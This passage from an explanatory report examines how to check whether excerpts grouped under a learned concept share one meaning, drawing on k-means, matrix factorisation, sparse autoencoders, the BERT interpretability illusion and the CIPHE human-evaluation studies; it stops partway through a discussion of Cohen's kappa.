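# Semantic homogeneity in unsupervised concept discovery: how to check that the excerpts grouped under one learned concept mean the same thing

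## What does unsupervised concept discovery produce?

Unsupervised concept discovery methods find recurring patterns in a neural network's internal representations without human labels. They take many text excerpts or image regions and return a set of concepts. Each concept is a group or a direction in the network's representations, together with the inputs that score highest on it. Researchers use these concepts to explain, and sometimes change, a trained model's predictions.

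In an older approach, a person chose the concepts beforehand and collected example images for each. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) notes how much work those collections took and describes how a method named ACE replaced them by clustering image segments automatically. A person who collects dog pictures knows what they have in common, but when an algorithm forms the groups, somebody has to check afterwards whether the members of each group share one meaning. This property is known as semantic homogeneity.

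### From excerpts to vectors

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which turns its input into new lists of numbers. The list that represents an excerpt at a chosen layer is its embedding. Similar excerpts tend to have embeddings that are close together, but what counts as similar depends on what the model learned in training. In a model trained to separate positive film reviews from negative ones, two sentences may have close embeddings just because both are negative about the film.

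In this report, an activation is the single number that measures how strongly one concept responds to one excerpt, though many papers use the word for the whole vector. A concept's top examples are the excerpts with the highest activations for that concept.

Four invented film-review sentences are enough to compare two of the methods. Their embeddings are also invented, with three numbers each instead of the hundreds a real model would produce.

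| Excerpt | Embedding | k-means group | Activation, concept 1 | Activation, concept 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worst film I have seen in years. | (4, 2, 0) | A | 2 | 0 |
| The script is dull. | (2, 1, 0) | A | 1 | 0 |
| My children laughed all the way through. | (0, 2, 4) | B | 0 | 2 |
| The script is dull, but my children laughed. | (2, 2, 2) | A | 1 | 1 |

### Clustering with k-means

The k-means algorithm sorts embeddings into k groups, where the user chooses k. It starts with k initial centres, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Each round lowers the sum of squared distances between the embeddings and their centres.

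Clustering puts every excerpt in exactly one group. With k = 2, the best split of the four sentences puts the mixed one with the two complaints, for a total squared distance of 6.0. Moving it to the laughing children gives 6.5, and the algorithm can stop at this slightly worse split if it starts from different centres. Either way, the output doesn't show that half of the mixed sentence belongs in the other group. Fel and colleagues say the main limitation of clustering is that it cannot represent an input that combines several concepts.

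The method is nonetheless used in practice. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to study how people use its assistant, Claude. A language model first extracts a short description of each conversation, such as its topic. The system then embeds the descriptions and clusters them with k-means, and a language model reads sample conversations from each cluster and writes a title for it. On 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics, the clusters placed conversations in the correct broad category 94% of the time, against 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that the system recovers broad categories, but a narrow cluster could still mix two different tasks from the same category without lowering the score.

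### Non-negative matrix factorisation

Matrix factorisation lets an excerpt belong to several concepts in different degrees. Jourdan, Picard and colleagues (2023), in *COCKATIEL*, applied it to text classifiers, using film and beer reviews. They first collect excerpts from reviews that the classifier puts in one class, for example "negative". An excerpt can be a whole review, a sentence of at least six words, or a clause; the team considered one or two words too unfocused to carry an explanation. The classifier turns each excerpt into an embedding at its last layer before the decision, and the embeddings become the rows of a matrix A. The algorithm then looks for two smaller matrices, U and W, that contain no negative numbers and whose product comes close to A:

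A ≈ UWᵀ, found by minimising ½‖A − UWᵀ‖²

The double bars stand for the sum of squared differences, entry by entry. Each column of W is a concept, represented as a direction in embedding space. Each row of U holds one excerpt's activations, one per concept. In the table, the directions (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2) rebuild all four embeddings exactly, and the mixed sentence is one part of each. Since no number is negative, concepts can only add to an embedding and cannot cancel each other, which favours a breakdown into parts.

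Concept activations are graded, so deciding which excerpts belong to a concept requires a threshold. Jourdan and colleagues count a concept as present when its activation is in the highest 10% of its values, which they found gave accurate and readable explanations. A stricter or looser threshold would change which excerpts belong to the concept.

They also compared the concepts with human categories. Annotators had marked the passages of 994 beer reviews that dealt with appearance, aroma, palate or taste, while the classifier had learned only from the overall rating. For each aspect, they picked the concept that best matched the marked passages, as measured by F1, which combines the share of the concept's text that was marked with the share of marked text that the concept found. With 20 concepts, the best match scored 69.4 out of 100 for appearance and 32.4 for palate. So a method without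 aspect labels can recover something close to a human category, though the match for palate was weak. The comparison covers only the best-matching concept for each aspect and leaves the others untested.

### Sparse autoencoders

Many neurons in a network are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated things, so a single neuron often can't be treated as one concept. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, give the example of a neuron in an image model that responds both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. In their own small language model, one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

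One proposed cause of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. Bricken and colleagues show that training can favour a polysemantic neuron even without superposition. Suppose that four equally common contexts each have a different next word, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on only for the first context, the model predicts that case perfectly and guesses among three words in the others, for an average loss of about 0.8. If the neuron is on for two contexts, the model always guesses between two words, and the average loss falls to about 0.7.

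A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the embeddings of the first in order to pull such mixtures apart. It works in two steps:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)  
x̂ = Dz + c

Here x is an embedding, usually of a single token in its context. The encoder multiplies x by a learned matrix E, adds b, and sets negative results to zero (ReLU). The result is the sparse code z, which has one entry for each latent, nearly all of them zero. The decoder computes x̂, a reconstruction of x, by summing the columns of D weighted by the entries of z and adding a constant c. Each column of D is the direction of one latent, and the matching entry of z is that latent's activation.

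Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the activations, and a larger λ pushes more of them to zero. Some designs drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest activations. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) used this kind of SAE on a classifier of news articles in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. The classifier's embeddings have 768 numbers per token, and the SAE has 6,144 latents, of which 8 can be active at once. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons.

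Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, prefer the word "latent" to "feature" because the method is meant to determine whether these units match the features of the original model.

### How a concept gets its name

These algorithms don't output names for the concepts they find. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) notes that SAEs learn to measure concepts but do not describe them in natural language, and the same is true of a k-means centre or a column of W. A person or a model has to label each concept by looking at its top examples.

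In the COCKATIEL study, the researchers named the concepts themselves. To show which words and clauses matter most to a concept, the method removes each one from an excerpt in turn and measures how far the concept's activation falls. From these the researchers chose names such as "the worst movie", "middling movie" and "boring/stupid movie". They acknowledge that someone else might have chosen different names.

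A language model can do the same job faster. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) includes instructions for a language model that receives the texts with the highest activations and texts with an activation of zero. The model lists what the first set has in common, giving more weight to the strongest examples and leaving out anything that also occurs in the second set. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes the same contrast between strongly activating and zero-activating documents. In both cases, the language model doesn't see texts with activations between the two extremes.

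That middle range can look quite different. In the news classifier, Kerrigan and colleagues found a latent whose top examples all concern nuclear weapons, but which activates more weakly on international conflict in general. Another latent's top examples are about the Space Shuttle, but it also responds weakly to the verb "shuttled" in a story unrelated to space. Bricken and colleagues measured the effect for a latent that responds to Arabic script. When it is barely active, 25% of the tokens are in Arabic script, compared with 98% when its activation is above 5. They chose this latent because its meaning was easy to check, so it is probably a more favorable case than most.

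Different concepts can also get nearly the same name. Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025) used *Interpreto*, a software library for concept discovery, to learn 20 concepts from 100 news texts, and had a small language model label them. The first ten labels include "Proper Noun Indicators", "Entity Names", "Named Entity Indicators", "Entity References" and "Proper Nouns or Named Entities", which name five mathematically different directions. The labels depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. When a concept makes no sense, the fault may lie in the model being studied, the learned concepts or the labelling, and Poché and colleagues say that the field lacks ways to determine which.

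### Why one meaning is not guaranteed

Fel and colleagues show that all three methods approximate A by a product of two matrices, under different constraints. In k-means, each row of U has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. In non-negative matrix factorisation, neither matrix can have negative entries. In a sparse autoencoder, a neural network computes U, and only a few entries per row can be nonzero. The constraints trade accuracy against simplicity. On ResNet50, a standard image classifier, k-means had a relative reconstruction error of 0.66 with 95% of the coefficients at zero, while non-negative matrix factorisation had an error of 0.57 with 44% at zero.

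This problem has no term for meaning. K-means looks for compact groups, and a compact group can hold two topics that the model represents similarly. The other two methods minimize reconstruction error, and a mixed concept can reconstruct the data very well. For example, an SAE trained on the four review sentences with room for a third latent could give the mixed sentence its own direction, (1, 1, 1), and reconstruct the sentences equally well. With the usual scaling of all directions to length one, the mixed sentence adds about 4.5 to the sparsity penalty when two latents share it and about 3.5 when it has its own. The objective is therefore lower with a latent for "dull script and laughing children" than with the sentence split into its two simpler ideas.

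Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) point out in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* that many different sets of directions can reconstruct the same embeddings equally well, so reconstruction error can't be used to tell which set is meaningful. Small changes in the sparsity, the number of latents or the random starting point can produce very different concepts. Bricken and colleagues found no satisfactory single measure of whether their autoencoder was working, and relied partly on inspecting the concepts by hand.

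Some authors are more confident. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls SAE latents "highly monosemantic", which means that each has a single meaning. This is plausible if each text combines a few concepts from a very large set, because a description that uses only a few active latents then has a fair chance of finding those concepts. But this reasoning relies on assumptions about the data and the model that may hold for some latents but not others.

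A wrong name does the most damage when someone acts on it. To reduce bias, *L'équité dans le traitement automatique des langues* (Jourdan, 2024) removes from the embeddings the COCKATIEL concepts that contribute most to predicting a sensitive attribute. If a concept named "gender" also covers nursing vocabulary, removing it deletes both, and anyone who relies on the name will misjudge what the model has lost.

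## When do the excerpts in a group mean the same thing?

Whether two excerpts mean the same thing depends on which aspect a reader compares and at what level of detail. The aspect might be topic, judgement, style or grammar, and two excerpts can match in one and differ in another. The level of detail is how broad the categories within that aspect are. For example, reports on a tennis final and a football match have the same topic if the categories are as broad as "sport", but not if they are as narrow as "tennis". A claim of semantic homogeneity therefore has to state both the aspect and the level. A concept is semantically homogeneous for that aspect and level when all its excerpts fall into the same category.

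Let a(e) be the category of excerpt e. A concept G is homogeneous if a(e) = a(e′) for every pair of excerpts e and e′ in G. Real concepts rarely meet this condition fully. A simple measure of how close a concept comes is the share of its excerpts that belong to its most common category.

If the excerpts in a group are all about tennis, they are also all about sport, but excerpts about sport may not all be about tennis. Almost any group passes if the category is wide enough, such as "written in English", and almost none does if it is narrow enough, such as "the same words in the same order". Excerpts can also agree in one aspect and differ in another, as when ten complaints are about ten different products.

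### The battery cluster

*TaxCE* (Mukku, Nanda and Pyati, 2026) describes a system from Amazon that sorts customer feedback into a tree of topics. A language model cuts each review into short segments and labels each one, for example "Fast battery drain". The system embeds each segment together with its label, then clusters the embeddings with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points in dense regions without a preset number of clusters. In reviews from the online shop Flipkart, one cluster holds 847 segments about battery life. The table shows four of them.

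| Excerpt | Topic | Judgement | Specific issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| "battery life is insane" | battery | praise | excellent battery duration |
| "battery dies within 3 hours" | battery | complaint | fast battery drain |
| "battery level is not accurate" | battery | complaint | unreliable battery indicator |
| "batteries died after only 3 months" | battery | complaint | early battery failure |

All four excerpts share a topic, three share a judgement, and each raises a different specific issue. These four illustrate the variety in the cluster, so the proportions don't describe all 847 segments. The clustering put praise and complaint together even though the embedded labels included phrases as different as "Excellent battery duration" and "Fast battery drain". Topic evidently had more influence than judgement in these embeddings.

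Mukku and colleagues don't treat the mixture as an error, because in the next step a language model divides the cluster into the four issues in the last column.

Word form is also easy to confuse with meaning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "bank", which can mean a financial institution or the side of a river. Sentences that all contain "bank" share a word form but may use it in different senses. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examines neurons that standard measures flag as polysemantic. On inputs with ambiguous words, about 57% of the input pairs that activated these neurons shared a word form. Some of these neurons may therefore respond quite consistently to a word, and look polysemantic only to someone who compares its senses.

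Some excerpts are unclear without their context. In the Flipkart data, a doorbell owner writes about customer support, "they told me to move my router closer, but that didn't help". On its own, this could be a complaint about wireless range or about the support team. The full review suggests it is about the support team, and the language model's label for the segment carries this information into the clustering. A judge who sees only the excerpt could easily miscategorise it.

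### Four patterns inside a group

In the simplest pattern, every excerpt shares one property. "Phone dies in 2 hours" and "battery runs out quickly" describe the same fault in different words, so a group of such excerpts should have a single name.

Every two excerpts in a group can also share a property without any property being common to the whole group. An invented example is a group of three reviews, "The camera's battery is excellent", "The camera arrived a week late" and "The spare phone battery arrived a week late". Two are about a camera, two are about a battery and two are about late delivery, but none of these applies to all three. Philosophers call this family resemblance, after Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of games, which overlap in many ways without sharing one feature. Such a group can do well on a test that averages over pairs, but a name based on any one of the three properties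 would be wrong for one of the reviews.

Other groups combine two separate meanings, as with Bricken and colleagues' neuron for cats' faces and car fronts. Dividing its inputs into cats and cars gives two uniform groups. Similarly, separating praise from complaint in the battery cluster makes each part uniform in judgement. Division doesn't help with family resemblance, because any split of the three camera and battery reviews separates two that have something in common.

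Some groups also contain one meaning that varies in strength. The excerpts under "fast battery drain" range from a battery that lasts 3 hours to one that needs charging twice a day, and all of them describe a charge that runs out too soon. Splitting the group at ten hours would be arbitrary. But excerpts that seem to differ only in degree can also differ in meaning. "Batteries died after only 3 months" describes a battery that no longer holds a charge at all, rather than a milder case of one that dies within hours. Mukku and colleagues keep the two apart because a customer whose battery drains fast may need to change the power settings, while a customer whose battery has died should make a warranty claim.

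A concept's activation does not reliably measure this kind of strength. A weak activation can indicate a broader meaning, as with the nuclear weapons latent in the news classifier, or an unrelated one, as with the Space Shuttle latent.

### Precision and recall

All four patterns concern the excerpts inside a group. A group can be perfectly uniform and still leave out many excerpts with the same meaning, so a full check needs two measures. Let C be the set of excerpts that have the stated meaning, and N the set of excerpts that the concept includes:

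precision = |C ∩ N| / |N|  
recall = |C ∩ N| / |C|

Precision is the share of a group's members that have the meaning, and recall is the share of excerpts with the meaning that are in the group. The F1 score combines the two. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a related measure of error that adds up the excerpts wrongly left out and those wrongly included.

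A latent for "living room" shows how far precision and recall can differ. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether latents from Google's language model Gemma-2-9B could recognise sentences containing this phrase. They scored each latent by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random sentence with the phrase above a random sentence without it, so guessing gives 0.5. One latent scored 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on their French translations. They then had a language model translate "living room" into 15 languages. The latent was most active on the English phrase and did not activate at all on the French one.

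Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 sentences mention a living room, 60 in English and 40 in French, and that the latent activates on exactly the 60 English ones. Precision is 100% whether the stated meaning is "mentions a living room" or "contains the English phrase", but recall is 60% for the first, broader meaning and 100% for the second. Zhang and colleagues' error measure for the broader meaning is 40 sentences in 1,000, or 4%, which sounds small only because most of the sentences don't mention living rooms.

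A reader of the English members can't tell that the French sentences are missing. Readers can estimate precision from a sample of members, but to estimate recall they have to search the non-members, which are usually far more numerous. If one excerpt in 10,000 has the meaning and the concept misses half of these, a reader has to go through about 20,000 non-members to find one that was missed. Labels would solve this, but unsupervised discovery starts without them. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan et al., 2025) focuses on precision for this reason.

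Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, estimate something close to recall without labels. For each latent, they collect 15 text snippets that activate it and ask a language model to write 10 similar texts. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. They tested an SAE with about a million latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Among 1,347 latents that scored high on interpretability, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with 0.2 or less.

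The new texts might have been poor imitations, so human annotators compared them with the real examples without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a latent "indistinguishable" from its examples, against 83% of the texts that did activate it. The low scores therefore seem to reflect gaps in what the latents respond to. One known cause is absorption. For example, a latent for mathematics may stay inactive on algebra because a more specific latent activates instead.

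The 82 latents are 6% of those with high interpretability scores, but this may understate the problem. Of 10,000 sampled latents, only 2,061 passed the filters, which removed rare latents and those that stopped responding when their examples were shortened. The method also looks for missed examples only among texts similar to the known ones. Given 15 English sentences about living rooms, a language model would probably write ten more in English, so the "living room" latent would pass even if it didn't respond to living rooms described in other languages.

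### Distinctness, names and influence

A homogeneous concept need not be distinct from the others. The Amazon system produced "fast battery drain" from one cluster and "rapid battery depletion" from another. Both are uniform, and they describe the same fault. A concept can also be distinct but mixed. A neighbouring cluster about charging is clearly different from the battery clusters, but it contains both "charges super fast with USB" and "charging port melted the plastic". When Mukku and colleagues merged duplicates across clusters, an LLM judge's ratings rose by 0.7 for distinctness on a three-point scale, but by only 0.1 for coherence. The judge rated coherence from selected representative excerpts, so the 0.1 rise is little evidence about the remaining excerpts. Measures of overlap between concepts can find duplicates like the two battery concepts, but they don't show whether either concept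 is mixed.

A group can be easy to name even if its excerpts don't mean the same thing. In early trials, Mukku and colleagues gave a language model all 847 battery segments at once, and it summarised them in one or two broad topics such as "battery issues". That name is clear and fits every excerpt, but it covers both praise and complaints. A uniform group can also get an inaccurate name. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that picked out items related to Italy with an AUC of 0.989, although its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". They treat the label as wrong, which is plausible, but their Italian dataset can't rule out that the latent also responds to researchers' names in other texts.

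Homogeneity also doesn't show that a concept matters to the model's output. To measure influence, Le Bail and colleagues set a concept's activation to a constant such as zero and record how much the model's predictions change. They average the change over all sentences, and separately over only those that activate the concept. The two averages can differ widely for rare concepts. If a concept is active in 1% of sentences and removing it changes the prediction every time, the first average is 1% and the second is 100%. In their comparison of methods for text classifiers, their own method found the most monosemantic concepts but came second on influence, and they describe a trade-off between the two. The paper that introduced ACE, the image-clustering method, also lists coherence and importance as separate requirements.

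A neuron can influence a model's behaviour without having a single meaning. Barez and colleagues include this in their definition of a polysemantic neuron, which must respond strongly to two different meanings and affect the model's behaviour for both when its activation is changed. Conversely, a latent that responds only to the names of weekdays would be homogeneous, but removing it from a news classifier might not change any predictions.

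### Does the answer depend on who is asking?

Whether excerpts mean the same thing arguably depends on the reader's purpose. *Which Clustering Do You Want?* (2014) gives the example of film reviews, which one person may want to group by genre and another by sentiment, with neither grouping more correct.

How detailed the groups should be also depends on their purpose. Mukku and colleagues separate batteries that drain fast in remote controls from other fast-draining batteries because different product teams handle them. A company with a single battery team would have less reason to do so. Mukku and colleagues also tested how readily the system should merge similar issues. At the moderate setting, 77.9% of segments had a sufficiently similar topic in the finished tree. When the system merged related issues more aggressively, this fell to 68.2%, because the broader topics no longer resembled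 many of the segments. A company can't determine from these figures how much detail it needs.

The objection is right about the choice of aspect and level. But once someone has made that choice, whether an excerpt fits depends much less on purpose. A manufacturer and a shopper may want different groupings, but both can see that "outstanding battery life" is praise. An experiment in *Goal-Driven Explainable Clustering via Language Descriptions* (2023) works this way. It tested a clustering method that takes the user's goal as a sentence, using synthetic texts whose topic, language and style were known, so the same texts could be checked against three different standards. The method adapted to each goal, whereas earlier methods failed badly.

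A reader has to choose the property before reading the excerpts, because even unrelated excerpts are likely to have something in common. For example, if each of 20 independent properties is present in half of all texts, a reader who looks for any property shared by five random excerpts will find at least one about 47% of the time. A reader who named one property beforehand would find it in all five only 1 time in 32, or about 3% of the time.

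Even a well-specified test can miss a concept's meaning. Zhang and colleagues searched 36 SAEs for latents that respond to tokens beginning with a given letter. The closest match for "b" also responded to "getBean" and "listBox". A rule for "b" scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but had an F1 of only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the SAEs had learned something nearby, roughly "the letter near the start", which none of their descriptions captured well. Barez and colleagues also allow that a network may use a coherent unit of information that people have no word for. If a group fails the test for "begins with b", the tester can reject that meaning, but the excerpts may still share another that nobody has thought to test.

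## What can be learned by reading the excerpts?

Reading the excerpts can reveal a shared property that nobody had thought to test for, which makes it a good first check on a new concept. It is also easy to do badly, because people are quick to see patterns and researchers usually read the top examples, which are the most likely to resemble each other.

### A procedure for reading

A common shortcut is to read ten or twenty top examples and write down what they seem to have in common. The procedure below also involves reading examples, but adds safeguards from several studies.

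1. Draw excerpts at random from the concept's whole activation range, and keep them separate from the top examples.
2. Make up further sets of the same size from excerpts chosen at random from the whole text collection.
3. Shuffle the sets and hide the activations, the concept's current name and anything else that shows where a set comes from.
4. Have two readers work through the sets separately. For each set, they write down the shared property and list the excerpts that lack it. "No shared property" must be an acceptable answer.
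5. Compare the two properties and the two lists of exceptions, and only then reveal which sets were random.
6. Check the property on fresh excerpts from the same concept, because any handful of excerpts is likely to have something in common.

Many studies with human raters leave out weaker activations. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that earlier studies of image models showed people the images that activated a neuron most strongly and asked how well a description fitted them. The answers don't show whether the description also fits images that activate the neuron less strongly, or whether other images that fit the description activate the neuron at all.

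Sampling equally from each activation interval can give a misleading estimate of how many of a concept's excerpts fit its theme. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique of Anthropic's work on latents in its Claude models, notes that Anthropic displayed samples from evenly spaced intervals of activation. It calls for the share of activations in each interval to be reported, since these shares can be very unequal. Suppose that a concept has 1,000 excerpts with activations between 0 and 10, divided into five equal intervals. The lowest interval holds 900 excerpts, half of them off-theme, and the other four hold 25 each, all of which fit. Ten excerpts from each interval will include about 5 misfits in 50, or 10%, although 45% of the concept's excerpts are misfits. Even intervals are useful for seeing where the meaning changes, but an estimate for the whole concept has to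 weight each interval by the number of excerpts it holds.

Oikarinen and colleagues use a similar weighting to save money. They estimate that having three people check every image in a dataset against one neuron's description would cost about $600. Instead, they show people mainly the images that strongly activate the neuron and that a cheap image model rates as likely to match the description. They then weight each answer to correct for the image's higher chance of selection. This method needs about one-thirtieth as many labels as uniform sampling to reach similar accuracy.

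Readers should also write down what they think the excerpts have in common before they see anyone else's description. In *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three interpretability researchers examined latents from Gemma-2-9B. For each latent, they saw 20 excerpts, five from each quarter of the ranked activations, and descriptions written by three language models. One researcher read the descriptions first. For a latent described as "missing", this researcher searched the excerpts for that idea, found few matches and rejected the description, then later noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and reversed the decision. The same thing happened with two more latents. The other two researchers read the excerpts first and made no such reversals. Three people are too few to establish a general effect, but hiding the descriptions at the start takes no extra effort.

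### The BERT illusion

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how misleading top examples can be. They ran 624,712 sentences through BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The sentences came from four collections: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. BERT turned each sentence into an embedding of 768 numbers, and the team treated each position in the embedding as a neuron. For a given neuron, they took the ten sentences with the highest activations in one collection.

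For comparison, the researchers also ranked sentences along random directions, which combine all 768 numbers with random weights, and assembled sets of ten randomly chosen sentences. Two annotators judged whether each set showed a pattern. They knew which collection the set came from, but not whether its sentences were top examples or a random draw. A pattern could be a topic, a phrase or a structural feature such as equal length, as long as at least three of the ten sentences shared it.

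| Source of the ten sentences | Number annotated | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did | Average sentences in a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 2 (8%) | 3 (12%) | 6.80 |
| Random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 6 (18%) | 0 | 6.89 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 4 (14%) | 11 (38%) | 14 (48%) | 5.05 |

The gap between 80% and 14% is far too large to be chance, so the annotators were mostly seeing real similarities. But random directions did as well as neurons, so a clear pattern in ten top examples is no evidence that a direction has a special role in the model. Sparse autoencoders need their own random baselines, because training selects their directions.

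The patterns also changed with the collection. Among the Quora questions, the top sentences for neuron 221 ask about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. In the Wikipedia passages, the top sentences begin with a date and report events as different as a wartime air battle and a band's record deal. In the novels, characters take things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Anyone who had read only one of these collections could have confidently given the neuron a name that didn't fit the other two. On average, the team counted 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections.

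Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. One is that each collection covers only a small part of English. A linear classifier could identify with high accuracy which collection an embedding came from, so the sentences furthest along a given direction lie in a different region for each collection.

Another is that BERT places similar sentences close together. The ten sentences furthest along a direction are often near neighbours, and neighbours tend to look alike whatever the direction means. To test this, the team compared the distances among the top ten with the distances from each of them to its nearest neighbours. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two sets overlapped by 0.026 when annotators had seen a pattern and by 0.010 when they hadn't. The difference was clear for all collections combined, but could have been chance in the two drawn from Wikipedia.

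Some unusual sentences also appeared repeatedly among the top examples. A Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons, and the 1% of Quora sentences furthest from the rest made up 48% of all top examples. The illusion persisted when the team removed the most distant 10% of sentences, so these outliers don't explain it.

The last proposed cause is annotator error. One annotator recorded 40 patterns in 25 directions, while another recorded 23 patterns in 40 directions. Annotator error probably explains some of the patterns in random sets, but not why top examples had so many more, because the annotators didn't know which sets were which.

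BERT does have some directions with a consistent meaning. The team sorted each collection's sentences into five bands by activation and counted how often each of 915 common words occurred in each band. Within a single collection, the count rose or fell steadily across the bands for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Such a trend appeared in all four collections for 1.9% of pairs, still far more than chance would produce. Most links between a neuron and a word therefore appeared in only some of the collections.

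### Does the illusion affect newer concepts?

Mixing several kinds of text may reduce the problem. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that each promote one particular next word, and argues that such neurons are more likely to behave consistently. Its texts come from the Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets, and each set of top examples came from at least two of them. The paper concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's highest activations came from only one kind of text.

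The BERT results suggest that this is a risk. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared a neuron's top ten activations in two collections, the ranges overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other 62%, every top example from one collection had a higher activation than every top example from the other, so the top ten from the merged collections would have come entirely from one of them. It is therefore safer to read the top examples from each kind of text separately.

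Sparse autoencoders may produce more consistent concepts than BERT's neurons, but their top examples are also unrepresentative. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), accuracy on an intruder test was up to 20% higher for excerpts from the top tenth of activations than for those from the bottom tenth. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) tested several latents whose descriptions all mention coffee, using ten words for each latent that should activate it strongly according to its description. None of the latents responded clearly more to its own words than to the words chosen for the others. The test was small, but its results don't support the fine distinctions in the descriptions.

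### CIPHE and the random cluster

*CIPHE* (Eklund, Forsman and Drewes, 2024) bases a measurement on people's reading of whole documents. The study recruited 60 people online and gave them ten articles from each of ten clusters of news articles. Participants could open and read every article. They removed any they thought didn't belong, named the group, and rated how easy the two tasks were.

The removal step, which the team calls the inclusion task, gives an estimate of precision:

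CP = (|I₁| + |I₂| + … + |Iₙ|) / (n × m)

Here n is the number of participants, m is the number of articles, and Iᵢ is the set of articles that participant i kept. If three participants keep 10, 8 and 6 of 10 articles, CP is 24/30, or 0.8. Each participant decides what the theme is, so CP measures how well the articles fit the participants' own interpretations. CP doesn't measure recall, because participants don't see the articles outside the cluster.

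In one cluster, eight of the ten articles were about Greek protests over Macedonia's name and two were about a hostage. Its CP was about 0.8, which roughly matches the share of articles on the main topic. Across all clusters, CP ranged from 0.52 to 0.94. Even the cluster about American football players who knelt in protest scored below 1.0, because many participants removed at least one article from each cluster, seemingly at random.

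The team had also included a cluster of unrelated articles, which the model had grouped because they were similar in length. It scored between 0.53 and 0.60, depending on the instructions, so participants kept more than half of the articles. Eklund and colleagues had expected a lower score. They suggest that the high score is partly due to apophenia, the tendency to see meaningful connections between unrelated things. Many participants also called the group something like "UK news", which was correct but too broad to be useful. Others chose "TV News" or "Celebrity news", which fit fewer of the articles.

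The instructions may have added to the effect. One version told participants that the texts in each group have something in common, which makes it harder to conclude that they don't. But the team also replaced anyone who hadn't removed any articles in the whole survey, which would tend to lower the scores.

CP can't be read as a simple percentage, because even a random cluster scores above zero. If unrelated articles score about 0.55, a cluster with a CP of 0.70 is only a third of the way from random to perfect. Without the random cluster for comparison, someone might think a cluster that scored 0.70 was mostly sound.

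### Why agreement between readers is not enough

The team built another cluster from five articles about legalising cannabis and five about IT security leaks. Its CP was low, as it should be. But it scored well on a second measure, of interpretation and agreement, which averaged how often participants kept the same articles, how few different selections they made, how similar their names were, and how easy they found the two tasks. Most participants picked one of the two topics, found it easy to remove the other, and gave the remaining articles a similar name.

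Suppose 20 people read a cluster of five cannabis articles and five IT security articles. If all of them keep the cannabis articles, CP is 0.5 and they agree perfectly. If ten keep cannabis and ten keep IT security, CP is still 0.5, but only 90 of the 190 possible pairs of readers made the same choice. The cluster is equally mixed in both cases, but agreement depends on whether readers happen to prefer the same half. It is therefore more useful to look at which articles they removed. If every reader removes the same five, those five may well be a second theme.

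*Comparing Human-Perceived Cluster Characteristics through the Lens of CIPHE*, a follow-up by Eklund, Forsman and Drewes with 312 participants, drops the combined score and reports its components separately, because a higher combined score does not always mean a more coherent cluster.

Readers can also agree on a property that has nothing to do with the concept. The clustering algorithm in the follow-up leaves out texts that don't fit any cluster, and the team showed these leftovers to participants as if they were a cluster. The leftovers had the lowest precision for news articles and Wikipedia biographies, as expected, but for Yelp reviews they did better than a real cluster about vets. Most of them were restaurant reviews, because most reviews on Yelp are. The label "restaurant reviews" is therefore correct, but it describes Yelp reviews in general. Showing readers random sets of texts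 from the same collection reveals this mistake, since they will give those sets the same label. Eklund and colleagues suggest telling readers what the whole collection has in common and asking for something narrower.

In the BERT study, the two annotators agreed most often where their readings were least reliable. They disagreed on only 8% of the neurons, compared with 38% of the random sets. They agreed because the sentences did look alike, but in another collection they would have agreed on a different pattern.

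Some agreement is also due to chance. If two readers each find a pattern in 90% of sets, independently of each other, they will agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

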